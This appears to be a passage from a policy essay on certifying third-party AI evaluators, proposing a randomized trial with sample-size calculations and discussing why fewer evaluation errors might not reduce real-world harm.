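They take most seriously the objection that buyers may not care about the certificate. They propose building it into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks, and they cite SOC 2, which spread because large customers demanded it. But the template SOC 2 reports that followed suggest that purchasing rules can create demand for a certificate without making it informative.

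A survey they cite suggests why buyers may not notice the difference. Among 56 people working in venture capital, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but investors who can't judge a company's AI practices will probably struggle to judge its certificate too.

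### Certifying evaluators in random order

Most trials of new assurance methods test whether people can use them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, but the researchers don't attempt to show that a better process causes better outcomes, which they say would take long-term studies across several fields.

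A trial of the certificate could test one part of that claim, whether certified evaluators make fewer serious errors. To avoid a selection effect, the researchers would recruit only evaluators that want the certificate, then randomly choose half to be allowed to apply now and have the rest wait 18 months.

Every evaluator would register each evaluation before starting it, so nobody could quietly drop a bad one. A separate team would re-run a random sample without knowing which group the evaluator belonged to. The researchers would define a serious error in advance, perhaps as a mistake that changes the report's conclusion or makes its score unusable.

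Researchers should count errors from the date of the lottery, because evaluators may improve while preparing for the audit. They should also keep evaluators in their original group even if they fail the audit or give up. Otherwise the certified group would contain only evaluators good enough to pass, and selection would bias the comparison.

Registration and re-runs may make both groups more careful, as repeat measurements seem to have done in Gujarat. The trial would then measure only the certificate's effect beyond that of being checked. Certified evaluators might also start taking easier jobs, which would lower their error rate without any improvement in their work. To guard against this, the researchers could give every evaluator the same few models, including some trained to have a hidden ability. This would also catch errors that an exact re-run would miss.

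Suppose 30% of reports from the waiting group contain a serious error, and the certificate lowers this to 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of reports to re-run in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. If the re-runs found only half the errors, the observed rates would be 15% and 10%, and each group would need about 680 reports.

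The formula also assumes that the reports are independent of each other, which reports from the same evaluator are not. If Ridgeway's staff misunderstand how to separate their questions, they will probably repeat the mistake in many reports. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports from each evaluator and ρ measures how alike they are. With a ρ of 0.1, which is only a guess, each group would need:

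| Reports re-run per evaluator | Reports per group | Evaluators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 406 | 82 |
| 10 | 551 | 56 |
| 30 | 1,131 | 38 |

Re-running more reports from each evaluator helps less and less, and with fewer than about 29 evaluators in each group, no number of reports would be enough. There may not be that many independent evaluators of the most advanced models, so a trial would probably have to include firms that test ordinary business systems. A trial with a dozen evaluators per group and ten reports each could detect a fall from 30% to 10%, but would easily miss a smaller improvement. Re-running reports from before the lottery would allow a somewhat smaller trial, since researchers could adjust for how accurate each evaluator already was.

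A large enough trial could also compare the design choices. Researchers could randomly decide which certified evaluators choose their own assessor and, separately, which face blind re-runs. This would help show which changes matter most, a question the Gujarat experiment left open.

### Why fewer errors might not mean fewer harms

Suppose evaluators write 1,000 reports a year, and certification cuts their serious errors from 300 to 200. Perhaps ten of the 100 avoided errors would have hidden a danger, while the others would have exaggerated one or concerned a harmless ability. The certificate prevents one harm if developers act on four of those ten warnings and one of the four models would otherwise have hurt somebody, but it prevents none if developers ignore all ten. These numbers are invented, but each step needs its own evidence. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for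 AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of CDT similarly calls for audits that can change what companies do, arguing that outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe.

The certificate could make reports more accurate and still increase harm. If buyers reward certified automated tests, Ridgeway's competitors may run more of those and fewer agent tests, which are harder and which the certificate doesn't cover. Fewer people would then be looking for the dangers that agents pose. The trial should therefore record how many tests of each kind every evaluator runs.

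Measuring harm directly would be much harder. If one release in 100 led to a serious incident, and the certificate cut that rate by a tenth, a trial would need nearly 150,000 releases in each group to detect the difference. Researchers could more realistically record what developers do after an unfavourable report, such as delaying a release, strengthening a safeguard or hiring a different evaluator next time.
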